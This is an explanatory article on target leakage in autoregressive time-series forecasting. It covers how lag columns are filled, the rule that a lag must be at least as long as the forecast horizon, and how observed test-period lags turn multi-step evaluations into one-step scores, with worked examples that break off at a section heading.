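# Target leakage in autoregressive forecasting: how the way lags are computed changes what a test score means

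## What does a forecaster know at the moment of forecasting?

Autoregressive forecasting methods predict a quantity from its own earlier values. They suit quantities such as electricity demand, shop sales and indoor temperature, because each hour or day tends to resemble the one before. Forecasters usually test such a model on past data that they did not use to fit it. The data file contains every value from the test period, including values that a forecaster would not yet have had when the forecast was due. Target leakage is the use of those unavailable values to make the forecast.

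Suppose an electricity supplier records a town's demand every hour and, at midnight, forecasts demand for each of the next 24 hours. To test a model, an analyst arranges last year's records in a table with one row per hour. The row for 5 a.m. contains the demand to be predicted and a "lag 1" column with the demand one hour earlier, at 4 a.m. The supplier would not have the 4 a.m. reading at midnight, so a model that uses it is tested with information that would be unavailable when forecasting. A "lag 24" column avoids this problem because it contains the demand at 5 a.m. the previous day, which the supplier would already have.

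The lag 1 column would be valid if the supplier issued a new forecast every hour for the next hour alone, because the 4 a.m. reading would then be available in time. Whether the column is valid depends on when the supplier issues the forecast, which the table doesn't record.

### Terms

The target, written y, is the quantity to forecast, and y(t) is its value at time t. Lag k is the target's value k time steps before the predicted time. TH Köln's *n2n_predict_with_covariates*, a beginner's guide to an hourly forecasting program, describes lag 1 as the value one hour ago and lag 24 as the value at the same hour yesterday. Here "ago" means before the predicted hour, so in the supplier's 5 a.m. row, lag 1 is the 4 a.m. value, even though the forecaster is working at midnight. The guide also warns that the program finds lags by counting rows, so if the record skips an hour, "lag 24" may be the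 value from 25 hours earlier.

Some software instead dates each row by the time the forecast is made. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes an open-source application for statistical analysis in which the row dated t has y(t+h) as its target and every predictor dates from t or earlier. The newest reading in such a row is lag h relative to the predicted time, whatever the column is called.

An exogenous input, written x, is any predictor other than the target and its past, such as the weather or the calendar. The forecast origin is the latest time for which the forecaster has data when issuing the forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls it the last known data point. The horizon, h, is the number of steps from the origin to the predicted time, and H is the longest horizon in the forecast. For the supplier, the origin is midnight, the 5 a.m.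 forecast has h = 5, and H is 24. A lag is available at the origin when it is at least as long as the horizon, so in the 5 a.m. row lag 24 is available and lag 1 is not.

*SLiDE* (2026), a paper on forecasting with exogenous inputs, lists what a forecaster knows at any origin: all values of the target and the exogenous inputs up to the origin, and whatever figures for those inputs over the next H steps are available at that moment. These future figures may themselves be forecasts, such as tomorrow's temperature, and may turn out wrong. The list includes no target values from after the origin.

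A one-step forecast has h = 1. In *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) define multi-step forecasting as predicting the next H values of a series from its history, with H greater than 1. The supplier's midnight forecast is multi-step.

To measure accuracy, the analyst divides the record in time. The model learns its coefficients from the training period, and the analyst then compares its forecasts with what happened in a later, held-out test period. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, writes the error as

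e(T+h) = y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h | T),

where T is the end of the training data, ŷ (read "y-hat") is a forecast, and the bar means "given the data up to". The part after the bar matters a great deal. Counting hours from midnight, ŷ(5 | 0) is the forecast of 5 a.m. demand made at midnight, and ŷ(5 | 4) is the forecast of the same demand made at 4 a.m. They are different forecasts, usually with different errors, yet in a spreadsheet both would sit in the 5 a.m. row under the heading "prediction".

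### Why a finished table misleads

In regression as most analysts first learn it, the rows might be houses or patients, and their order does not matter. The developers of sktime, a Python library for time series, explain that regression predicts entries in one column from the other columns, while forecasting predicts new rows. At midnight, the supplier has no values in the 5 a.m. row for demand or for lags 1 to 4. A year later all of those cells are full, because the software makes each lag column by copying the target column down by the length of the lag, and it does this for rows after the forecast origin exactly as it does for rows before it.

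Lagged values that a forecaster would not have had can be hard to spot in a table. *Lagged features for time series forecasting*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, starts from 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals. Its code shifts the counts by one, two and three hours, by a day and by a week, and adds running averages, maxima and minima. Empty cells appear only in the top rows, which lack enough earlier data, and the tutorial drops those rows, leaving 17,210. The last row has a count of 49 rentals, along with counts of 61, 90 and 89 from the three hours before. Someone who forecast that hour a day ahead would have had none of those three numbers.

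The tutorial's task is to predict the next hour's demand, and the table is right for that task. But an analyst who wanted a day-ahead forecast would get the same table from the same code, even though some of its lag values would not yet be known when the forecast was made. Splitting the rows by date does not fix this. The tutorial warns against shuffling the rows at random and places the test rows after the training rows, with a 48-hour gap between them. This stops the model from learning from rows later than the ones it must predict, but it does not remove any lag values from the test rows.

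The sktime developers give an example where this goes wrong without any error message. They want to forecast a monthly series of airline passenger numbers up to three years ahead. They hold back the last 36 months and train a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on windows of ten past values. Given a test table with 36 rows and ten columns, the forest returns 36 numbers. These are separate one-step forecasts that use the latest data, including data from inside the test period.

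Common definitions of leakage do not quite cover this. Hewamalage and colleagues and *4Cast Lab* both define it as using information in training that would be unavailable when the forecast is made. In the airline case, the forest learned only from the training months, so inspecting the training code would reveal no problem. Future information entered during testing, through the inputs to the trained model. A definition for autoregressive models has to cover testing as well as training.

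Whether the 36 numbers are useful depends on what the forecasts are for. According to *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), forecasters should ideally test a method in the situation in which they will use it. The easy calculation is close to the right one for someone who will receive each month's passenger figure before forecasting the next month. It is the wrong test for someone who must plan three years ahead today, because they won't have those monthly figures when they make the forecast.

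### Three ways to fill the lag column

An analyst who has seen the problem must still put something in the lag 1 column of the test table. Count the hours from the midnight origin again, so that y(0) is the midnight reading and y(1) the reading at 1 a.m. Let ŷ stand for the model's own forecasts, and ỹ ("y-tilde") for the predictions of a separate model that takes only exogenous inputs. The lag 1 cells of the first five rows then look like this:

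| Hour to forecast | Observed lags | Recursive lags | Exogenous-only predicted lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | y(0) | y(0) | y(0) |
| 2 a.m. | y(1) | ŷ(1) | ỹ(1) |
| 3 a.m. | y(2) | ŷ(2) | ỹ(2) |
| 4 a.m. | y(3) | ŷ(3) | ỹ(3) |
| 5 a.m. | y(4) | ŷ(4) | ỹ(4) |

The top row is the same in every column because the midnight reading is on file. (An analyst who lets the separate model fill the whole column would have ỹ(0) there.)

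Observed lags are recorded values copied down from the target column, so each row is in effect a forecast from a new origin one hour earlier. Giles (2013), discussing a regression with one lagged value of the target and some exogenous inputs, calls this static forecasting, the usual term in econometrics. Static forecasting is possible only in hindsight, when the later values of the target are already in the file.

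With recursive lags, the analyst cannot fill the column beforehand. The model forecasts 1 a.m. from the midnight reading, that forecast becomes lag 1 in the 2 a.m. row, the model forecasts 2 a.m., and so on. Giles calls this dynamic forecasting and points out that a forecaster looking two or more periods ahead has to use it, because the true values do not exist yet. When a model has several lags, forecasts replace readings gradually. Ben Taieb and colleagues show that the inputs to a model with d lags include some observed values up to step d and only forecasts after that. If the supplier's model used lags 1, 2 and 3, the 2 a.m. row would hold one forecast and two readings, and from 4 a.m. onwards all three lags would be forecasts.

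Exogenous-only predicted lags require two models. The first predicts demand for the whole test period at once, using only the weather and the calendar. The analyst shifts these predictions down by one row to create the lag column for the second model, which produces the final forecast. The column contains no demand readings from the test period, but like a column of observed lags, it is complete before the second model runs. The term "precomputed lags" covers both.

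Some forecasting tasks rule out recorded values of the target altogether. In the UrbanAI 2025 Challenge, a contest on predicting indoor temperatures, entrants had to predict the full sequence for a period of months from exogenous data only. Gokhman (2025), in *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge*, explains that this mirrors working conditions in which the true temperatures are unavailable when the model runs. Gokhman's models predicted 96 temperatures directly from 96 time steps of weather and thermostat settings. An entrant whose model used lagged temperatures would have had to generate them.

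Published work does not always make clear which values it used as lagged inputs. Saha and Shinde (2026), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Physics for Scalable Long-Term Building Temperature Prediction*, predict temperatures in 123 zones of a building, using inputs that include the temperatures one, three and six hours earlier. They train on the first half of 2022 and validate on 53,292 time steps from the second half, but do not state whether the lagged inputs during validation were recorded temperatures or the model's own predictions. The validation would test short-range forecasts if they were recorded temperatures, but whether the model stays accurate for months if they were its own predictions.

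### A running example

Real series have trends, daily cycles and gaps that make it hard to see what the lag column alone contributes. A small artificial series avoids this:

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + x(t) + e(t)

Here x and e are random numbers with mean zero and variance 1, drawn afresh at every step and independently of each other. The model is about the simplest that has both a lag and an exogenous input. *Forecasting with Exogenous Regressors*, in the documentation of the Python econometrics library arch, uses the same form with two inputs instead of one.

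Here y is the town's demand, measured as a departure from its usual level. The term 0.9 y(t−1) carries nine tenths of the last hour's departure into this hour. The term x(t) is an outside influence that the forecaster can observe, such as the weather, and we assume for now that the forecaster knows it in advance. The term e(t) is the shock, which is everything else that moves demand in that hour. Nobody can foresee it, and it can be seen only afterwards, through its effect on y. A shock or outside influence of size 1 still adds 0.9 to demand one hour later, about 0.59 after five hours, and about 0.08 after a full day.

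The variance of y follows from the equation. Over a long run it settles at a constant value V, and because last hour's demand is independent of this hour's push and shock, the variances of the three terms add up:

V = 0.81 V + 1 + 1, so V = 2/0.19 = 10.53.

The factor 0.81 is 0.9 squared. The corresponding standard deviation is about 3.2, more than three times that of a single push or shock, because the memory term makes past pushes and shocks accumulate.

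The three fillings give different numbers for the lag in the 2 a.m. row. Suppose the midnight reading is y(0) = 2, the push at 1 a.m. is x(1) = 1 and the shock is e(1) = −0.5. Demand at 1 a.m. is 1.8 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.3, which is the observed lag. A forecaster at midnight who knew the equation and the push, and used the shock's average of zero, would have forecast 1.8 + 1 = 2.8, which is the recursive lag. A separate model whose only input was that hour's x would do best to predict 1, because it lacks the midnight reading. The observed lag differs from the recursive one by e(1), a shock that had not yet happened at midnight.

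## When is a lagged value of the target a leak?

In *Leakage in data mining* (2012), Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". They found earlier accounts too narrow for data that are not independent draws from one distribution, such as time series. To decide what is legitimate, they ask the analyst to define the model's goal explicitly. For the electricity supplier, that goal includes the hour at which the forecast is due.

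### The rule

A recorded lag is legitimate if it is on file at the forecast origin, so it must be at least as long as the horizon:

k ≥ h.

*Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026), a paper on error estimates for one family of forecasting models, applies the same condition to forecasts one, three and seven steps ahead. The inputs to an H-step forecast of time t include observations only up to t − H. This condition restricts only recorded values, so it allows recursive lags.

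Readings may also arrive late. Suppose the meters take two hours to report, so that at midnight the newest reading on file is from 10 p.m. The forecast origin is then 10 p.m., although the supplier issues the forecast at midnight. If h counts from the moment of issue and data arrive d steps late, the rule becomes

k ≥ h + d.

With d = 2, even lag 24 fails for the last two hours of the day, 11 p.m. and the following midnight. The 11 p.m. forecast has h = 23 and needs a lag of at least 25, because the previous evening's 11 p.m. reading arrives only at 1 a.m. A test table does not show this. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026), which describes frost forecasts for the next 12 hours, notes that its hour labels are a convention for evaluation and that users must allow separately for data delivery and model run time.

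The delay can also differ from record to record. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales that stores both the date an event happened and the date its record reached the system. For example, a corrected invoice for a March sale may arrive in May. A forecaster in April had only the uncorrected figure, so a test of an April forecast has to use that figure, even though today's file contains the corrected one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise calls for rebuilding historical data as they stood at the time, including revisions. It treats benchmark data in a model's training corpus as a separate problem.

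### How many rows leak?

The supplier's midnight forecast fills rows h = 1 to H, while each lag column has a fixed k. Lag k is admissible in the first k rows and leaks in the rest. For k shorter than H, the share of rows that leak is

(H − k)/H.

In the 24-hour forecast, lag 1 leaks in 23 of 24 rows (96%), lag 3 in 21 (88%) and lag 24 in none. If the supplier extends the forecast to a week, the horizon H is 168 hours and lag 24 leaks in 144 rows (86%), even though the code that builds the column is unchanged. If data arrive d hours late, more rows leak, and the share for lag k is (H − k + d)/H when k is at least d.

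The same count applies to the sktime developers' airline example, which has 36 test months and ten lags. If you forecast all 36 months from one origin, lag 1 leaks in 35 rows and lag 10 in 26. From the eleventh month on, all ten lags come from the test period.

The share of affected rows does not measure how much the leak improves the score, which depends on what the leaked value contains. In the running example, the 4 a.m. reading contains the shocks from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m., with weights 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and nobody could have predicted these shocks at midnight. In a series with little memory, they would barely affect 5 a.m. demand, so the leak would improve the score only slightly.

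### A copied cycle that changed the sign of a result

A leak of this kind can occur in a method that has nothing to train. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, study add-ons that supply a neural network with patterns from older data, beyond the stretch of recent values it takes as input. As a simple comparison they use a baseline that repeats the last full cycle of the series. With the origin at hour 0 and a cycle of L hours, the obvious formula is

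ŷ(h) = y(h − L).

Forecasting step h by copying the value from L steps earlier works for h up to L. For hourly data with a daily cycle, L is 24, so the forecast for hour 25 copies y(1), the first hour of the period to be forecast. Over a horizon of 336 hours, or two weeks, the last 312 forecasts (93%) copy future values, which matches the share Cakiroglu and colleagues report.

The correct formula repeats the last cycle that the forecaster has observed:

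ŷ(h) = y(1 − L + ((h − 1) mod L)),

where "mod L" means the remainder after dividing by L. Hour 25 now gets y(−23), the same reading as hour 1. Stated in lags, the formula uses lag 24 on the first day, lag 48 on the second and lag 336 on the fourteenth, so k is never less than h.

Cakiroglu and colleagues score a method by the percentage change in mean squared error on the test data relative to a trained network without the method, so a negative score means a smaller error. On ETTh2, a set of hourly records from an electricity transformer, the leaky copy scored −15% and the correct copy +6%. The faulty formula made the baseline look clearly better than trained networks when it was somewhat worse. The reversal is probably due to ETTh2's strong trend. As the series drifts, yesterday's value stays close to today's, and the leaky copy always has yesterday's value, while the correct copy has values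 up to two weeks old.

A gain of 15% would not have looked absurd, because the correct copy reduced the error by 8% to 44% on four of seven datasets when the networks could see only the last 12 time steps. Cakiroglu and colleagues instead noticed the mistake when they used the validation data to choose which lag to copy and got lag 2 for every smooth series. With the faulty formula, lag 2 gives the true value from two steps earlier throughout the two weeks, which is nearly the right answer for a smooth series. With the correct formula, it would repeat the last two readings 168 times.

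### Averages, differences and past errors

Models often take summaries of past values as inputs as well as the values themselves. A summary is admissible if the newest value in it is. The mean of w values ending at lag j,

[y(t−j) + y(t−j−1) + … + y(t−j−w+1)] / w,

therefore needs j ≥ h, or j ≥ h + d with late data, however long the window is. The condition is the same for a standard deviation, a maximum, or a difference such as y(t−j) − y(t−j−1).

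*Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) describes one-step-ahead forecasts of the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars. The inputs include lags 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12, means and standard deviations of the last 3, 6 and 12 values, the mean of the whole history and the latest change. None of them uses values later than t − 1, so none leaks when h = 1. If the same table were used to forecast six steps ahead, lags 6 and 12 would be the only columns built from past rates that didn't leak. The 12-value mean would leak because five of its values would come from after the forecast origin.

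An average can include the value to be predicted. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* (2016) describes an investment system that forecast the next day's direction of a market index with 70% accuracy. A reviewer reproduced its behavior exactly with a three-day average of prices centered on the current day, which included the next day's price. That price could be calculated from the average and the two prices already known. Kazemzadeh and Naderi found a similar fault in their own prototype, where a rolling feature included the sales of the day being forecast. They report the prototype's average percentage error of about 10% as a record of development and make no claim of accuracy from it.

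Other routine steps bring in later values. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), on meltwater lakes on the surface of ice, names three: filling gaps by interpolating between the readings on either side, smoothing with a centered window, and attaching season-wide statistics to every day of the season. All three are acceptable in a retrospective inventory of lakes but disqualify a forecast. The frost study discards any sample with missing values, because interpolation could fill the end of the input window with information from after the forecast was issued.

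Deleting later records before computing features can prevent such leaks. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting students' results from the activity logs of online course systems, requires the analyst to delete all records from after the cutoff before computing any summary, because averages computed earlier may already contain them. If the supplier's analyst cuts the demand file at midnight and then builds the lag columns, the software has no 4 a.m. reading to copy into the 5 a.m. row. The same cut has to apply to any exogenous column that contains the target in another form.

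Some methods also use a model's recent errors as inputs, and each error is calculated from the true value. *TEFL* (2026) describes a method that corrects forecasts this way. If the model forecasts 96 steps at a time, the error of a forecast's first step is available after one step, but the complete set of errors is available only after 96. The method therefore uses the errors of the forecast made exactly one horizon earlier.

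### Two ways of counting lags

Published advice can appear to contradict the rule k ≥ h. The *Lag Selection Guide* in the documentation of temporalcv, a Python package for validating time-series models, gives the rule of thumb "feature_lags <= horizon". For a five-step forecast, it marks y[t-1] to y[t-5] as safe and y[t-6] and older values as risky.

The difference lies in the meaning of t. The same guide describes a forecaster at time t who predicts y[t+h], so t is the forecast origin, and a lag is the number of steps back from the origin. A reading j steps before the origin is j + h steps before the predicted time, so the k in the rule k ≥ h equals j + h. For the supplier's 5 a.m. forecast, issued at midnight, the two counts compare as follows:

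| Reading | Lag from the predicted hour | Lag from the origin | On file at midnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 1 | −4 | No |
| 1 a.m. | 4 | −1 | No |
| Midnight | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 11 p.m. | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| 7 p.m. | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 p.m. | 11 | 6 | Yes |

If lags are counted from the origin, the values that the guide marks as safe are safe, but so are the 6 p.m. reading and every older one, because all of them were on file at midnight. The upper limit may help to keep a model small, but it doesn't prevent leakage. If lags are counted from the predicted hour, the rule of thumb allows lags 1 to 5, of which the first four leak, and warns against lag 6 and beyond, which are all admissible. An analyst who applies it to an ordinary table of shifted columns will keep the four leaking lags and may discard admissible ones.

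Some software counts lags back from the forecast origin, and some counts them back from the time being predicted. Microsoft's *Lag features for time-series forecasting in AutoML* explains that its automated forecasting tool builds lags relative to the horizon, so a user forecasting seven steps ahead can request lag order one and still get a valid column. The tool does this by adding rows to the training table in proportion to the horizon. The documentation of FLAML, another Microsoft tool for automated machine learning, describes a function that lags the target "to prevent data leakage", using y(t−1) and earlier values to predict y(t). A one-step shift is enough to forecast the next step, but a forecast five steps ahead would need a shift of five.

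### Rows that straddle the split

A separate leak arises in the training data. In a table for five-step forecasts, a row dated two hours before the test period has a target from inside that period. A model trained on this row learns from a value that was not yet known when the first test forecast was due. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) states that a training sample from time s, whose outcome becomes known at s + H, is usable for a forecast at time t only if s + H is no later than t. *4Cast Lab* describes the remedy as a "purge" of the last h − 1 training rows for h-step forecasts, a setting the application leaves to the user.

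A gap between training and test rows removes this leak, but not the one in the lag column. *Missing Gap for Multi-Step Forecasting*, an example in the temporalcv documentation, shows this by accident. It generates 500 values from a series in which each value is 0.85 times the previous one plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. It then fits a linear model to lags 1 to 4 and tests it as a four-step forecast, once with almost no gap and once with a gap of four. The mean absolute errors are 0.3887 and 0.3893. The page presents the second as the honest estimate, but every test row still contains lag 1, which is three steps too recent for a four-step forecast.

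The size of the errors confirms the leak. A forecaster who knew the equation exactly would have an expected absolute error of about 0.40 one step ahead and about 0.65 four steps ahead, because noise accumulates over the four steps. Both reported figures are therefore one-step errors. The package's automatic check, which halts when a model beats a naive forecast by more than 25%, halted for both versions.

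Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a leak across the split directly. They used 1,462 daily mean temperatures from 2013 to 2017 and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which predicted the temperature one, two or three days ahead from a window of recent days. In the leaky version they cut the whole record into windows and then divided the windows into training and test sets. In the clean version they divided the record first and built windows separately within each part. They ran each configuration about ten times and reported the reduction in error due to the leak:

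RMSE Gain = (clean error − leaky error) / clean error,

where the error is the root mean squared error. They compared three ways of dividing the record. The 2-way split trains on the first 80% and tests on the last 20%. The 3-way split reserves another 10% in between for tuning. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the record into ten consecutive blocks and tests on each block after training on the other nine, which usually include later days.

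| Window (days) | Days ahead | 2-way | 3-way | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.16% | 1.93% | 3.68% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.27% | 2.75% | 7.17% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15% | 4.60% | 4.81% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.46% | 1.64% | 19.29% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56% | 4.97% | 20.51% |

The small figures for the 2-way and 3-way splits are to be expected, because the test period comes last. A window that crosses the boundary belongs to a test row and contains earlier temperatures, which a forecaster would have had. In ten-fold cross-validation, a training row dated just after a test block takes its inputs from inside the block, so the model trains on values it must later predict.

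The larger figures need some caution because they come from one series and one type of network. The two versions also do not score exactly the same days, because dividing the record before computing the lags removes the opening rows of each part. For forecasts two days ahead, the clean ten-fold errors had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs, which is larger than the 0.40 difference that the 19.29% is based on. At three days ahead, the difference was 0.59 and the standard deviation was smaller.

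Hewamalage and colleagues, citing work by Bergmeir and others, argue that ten-fold cross-validation is valid for a purely autoregressive model if the model captures the series well enough to leave its errors uncorrelated. This condition is hard to meet for forecasts more than one step ahead. *4Cast Lab* points out that even the best possible forecasts at these horizons have correlated errors, because neighboring forecasts miss some of the same shocks. The jump in the ten-fold column between one day ahead and two or three days ahead fits this explanation, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

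Albelali and Ahmed gave the network recorded temperatures as test inputs in both of their versions. They use "clean" to describe how they separated training from testing. A model that is clean in this sense can still leak through its test lags if they include temperatures that would not yet have been recorded when the forecast is made.

### Is every observed lag in a test table a leak?

Practitioners disagree about whether recorded test-period values in a lag column are leakage. On a strict view, they always are. The temporalcv example follows this view for a model trained on data up to time 100. It treats lag 1 as acceptable in the row for time 101 but unavailable in the row for time 102, because y[101] comes after the training period. On a permissive view, an observed lag is legitimate whenever the working system will have the value in time for the forecast. The exchange-rate paper uses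 the true previous value in each forecast and calls its inputs leakage-free. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a shop that learns its sales at the end of each day and can use them to forecast the next day. The shop can enter the new figures as inputs without retraining the model.

Both views follow from k ≥ h once the schedule of forecasts is fixed. The strict view assumes that the forecaster issues everything from one origin at the end of the training data, so h grows by one with each row and lag 1 is admissible only in the first. On the permissive view the forecaster issues a new forecast at every step, h is 1 in every row, and lag 1 is always admissible. Many real schedules fall in between. If the supplier issues a forecast every six hours for the next six, h runs from 1 to 6 and starts again. The number of leaking rows in a day of 24 hours is then:

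| Column of observed values | New forecast every hour | Every six hours | Once, at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | 0 | 20 | 23 |
| Lag 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Lag 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table applies when readings arrive without delay. With a two-hour delay, lag 1 leaks in all 24 rows on every schedule, including the hourly one, and lag 6 leaks in 8 rows on the six-hourly schedule.

The working hours of a forecast's users can also change the answer. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that takes summary statistics over the whole day as inputs, so it can't be run until midnight. If its users work from nine to five, they first see the forecast on the day it predicts, which makes it a same-day forecast.

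Kazemzadeh and Naderi apply the distinction to forecasting daily sales for the next 30 days. They write that feeding recorded sales from the test period into the later steps would evaluate "a sequence of updated forecasts". Testing such a sequence is reasonable and gives a one-step score, but they rule out presenting the sequence as a single forecast issued for the whole 30 days. Some software requires the analyst to specify part of the forecast schedule in advance. According to the manual *Time Series in Driverless AI*, users of this commercial modeling tool set a gap and a horizon, on the principle that the training data should mimic the information available when the deployed model makes its predictions.

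## What does a score measure when test lags are taken from observed data?

Suppose the electricity supplier's analyst fills the lag 1 column with recorded demand for a whole year of test rows, runs the model on them and averages the squared errors. The average measures the error of forecasts made one hour ahead, even though the test covers a year. A test of one week or ten years would give the same figure, apart from chance.

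### Every row starts from a recorded value

In the running example, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + x(t) + e(t), take a model with exactly the right coefficients and a forecaster who knows x in advance. With an observed lag the model forecasts 0.9 y(t−1) + x(t), so its error is

y(t) − [0.9 y(t−1) + x(t)] = e(t).

The error is only that hour's shock. The formula does not include the model's forecast for the previous hour. Even if the model had overestimated 1 a.m. demand by 100, it would make the same forecast for 2 a.m., because the lag cell in the 2 a.m. row holds the 1 a.m. meter reading.

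Recursive lags lack this correction. Start again from a midnight reading of 2, and let x be 1, 0 and 0.5 over the next three hours and the shocks −0.5, −0.55 and −0.8:

| Hour | Demand | Forecast, observed lag | Error | Forecast, recursive lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 2.30 | 2.80 | −0.50 | 2.80 | −0.50 |
| 2 a.m. | 1.52 | 2.07 | −0.55 | 2.52 | −1.00 |
| 3 a.m. | 1.07 | 1.87 | −0.80 | 2.77 | −1.70 |

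At 3 a.m. the recursive forecast is 1.70 too high, of which 0.80 comes from that hour's shock and 0.90 from what remains of the two earlier shocks. Using the observed lag avoids the 0.90, because the 2 a.m. reading already contains the earlier shocks. Shocks of opposite sign would partly cancel, but over many days the recursive forecasts have larger squared errors.

### The same model with different lag columns

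With recursive lags, the error h steps after the origin has variance

(1 − 0.81^h)/0.19,

because the shocks since the origin add up with fading weights. This gives 1.00 for the first hour, 1.81 for the second, 3.43 for the fifth and 5.23 for the twenty-fourth. The variance levels off at 1/0.19 = 5.26. By then the midnight reading has lost its influence and the model is in free run, with only x and its own output to go on.

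Analysts often report R², which compares the mean squared error (MSE) with the variance of the target, here 10.53:

R² = 1 − MSE/10.53.

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and always predicting average demand gives 0. Every row below uses the same model and coefficients, and only the lag column differs.

| Lag 1 column | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Observed lags | 1.00 | 0.905 |
| Recursive lags, new origin every 6 hours | 2.58 | 0.755 |
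| Recursive lags, new origin every 24 hours | 4.33 | 0.588 |
| Recursive lags, free run | 5.26 | 0.500 |
| Exogenous-only predicted lags, from all past x | 5.26 | 0.500 |
| Exogenous-only predicted lags, from the same hour's x | 8.72 | 0.172 |

A supplier who forecasts a day ahead from midnight should expect an R² of 0.59 and a typical error (the square root of the MSE) of about 2.1. An analyst who tests the model on observed lags will report an R² of 0.905 and a typical error of 1.0.

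Lags predicted from exogenous variables alone can at best match the free run, since neither contains any information about past shocks. If the first model uses only the x of the hour it predicts, the predicted lags also omit the effect of earlier weather, and the MSE rises to 8.72.

The gap between the scores depends on how much memory the series has. If the coefficient in the equation is a instead of 0.9, the MSE with observed lags stays at 1.00, because the error is still the latest shock, while the free-run MSE is 1/(1 − a²).

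| Memory coefficient a | MSE, observed lags | R², observed lags | MSE, free run | R², free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.545 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.905 | 5.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.990 | 50.25 | 0.50 |

Using observed lags by mistake understates the free-run error by only about a tenth for the series with little memory, but by a factor of fifty when a = 0.99. Although x accounts for exactly half the variance of all three series, the R² with observed lags rises towards 1 as memory grows, mostly because the model is given the previous reading.

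### Repeating the last value

The extreme case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t).

The shocks don't fade, so if each has variance 1, the error variance h steps ahead is h. The one-step score is 1. The average score from a single origin is 12.5 over steps 1 to 24 and 168.5 over the 336 hours of a two-week forecast.

Hewamalage and colleagues note that the best possible forecast of a random walk, at any horizon, is the last known value, called the naïve or persistence forecast. A more complex model can beat this forecast only by luck, but the naïve forecast still looks excellent one step ahead by the usual measures. A random walk of 1,000 steps has an average variance of about 167 around its own mean. Using each value to predict the next has an MSE of 1 and therefore an R² of about 0.99. A longer test would raise R² further, although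 the forecast doesn't predict which way the series will move.

Plots can make one-step-ahead forecasts look more accurate than they are. The one-step-ahead naïve forecast is the actual series shifted right by one step, so the two lines seem to lie on top of each other. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that people notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, while the error is the vertical distance. From a single origin, the same method gives a flat line, which practitioners may mistake for a fault in the model, although it is the best forecast available for a random walk. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest plotting actual values against forecasts, without the time axis, and relying more on error measures than on plots.

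Repeating the last reading also works well in the running example, even though demand there is not a random walk. A forecaster who ignores the weather and uses 4 a.m. demand as the forecast for 5 a.m. gets an MSE of 2.11 and an R² of 0.80. Using the midnight reading for all of the next 24 hours gives an average MSE of 13.79 and an R² of −0.31, which is worse than always predicting the mean. An R² of 0.80 may therefore mean very little for a model with an observed lag 1, so the analyst needs to compare it with the naïve forecast's score.

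The naïve forecast must also use a reading of the same age as the model's newest lag. In the temporalcv example, the model's test rows contain lag 1, while the baseline repeats the value from four steps earlier. The model seems to halve the baseline's mean absolute error of 0.769. Repeating the value from one step earlier would give an expected error of about 0.41 on that series, so most of the model's lead comes from its more recent reading.

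### A measured case: the Duffing oscillator

A Duffing oscillator is a vibrating system whose spring gets stiffer as it stretches. *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (Kouw, 2020) uses recordings from an electronic circuit that behaves like one. The target is the displacement and the exogenous input is the driving force, both sampled about 610 times a second. Kouw fitted three models to one part of the recording and tested them on a separate 40,000-sample part, in which the driving force grows steadily stronger.

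Kouw ran each model over the test data twice. In the one-step test, the models received the two previous recorded displacements at every step. In the simulation test, as engineers call a free run, they used their own earlier predictions instead. The table gives the mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Model | One step ahead | Free run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard nonlinear model, fitted offline | 5.831 | 100.0 |
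| Linear model (no stiffening term) | 5.945 | 100.2 |
| Kouw's nonlinear model | 5.830 | 92.6 |

The free-run errors are 16 to 17 times as large as the one-step errors. The one-step errors also give almost no reason to prefer any of the three models. Leaving out the stiffening of the spring, the feature that defines the system, raises the one-step error by only 2%. The errors of the two nonlinear models differ by 0.02% one step ahead and by 8% in free run. These results come from a single recording, and even the free-run differences are modest.

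*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) uses the same circuit as a case study. On two of the three test signals, a linear model's one-step errors were about as small as a nonlinear model's free-run errors. When both models predicted one step ahead, the nonlinear model's errors were ten times smaller. A reader who compares published scores without checking how each author filled the lags could conclude that the linear model is as good as the nonlinear one.

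### Why the ranking of models can change

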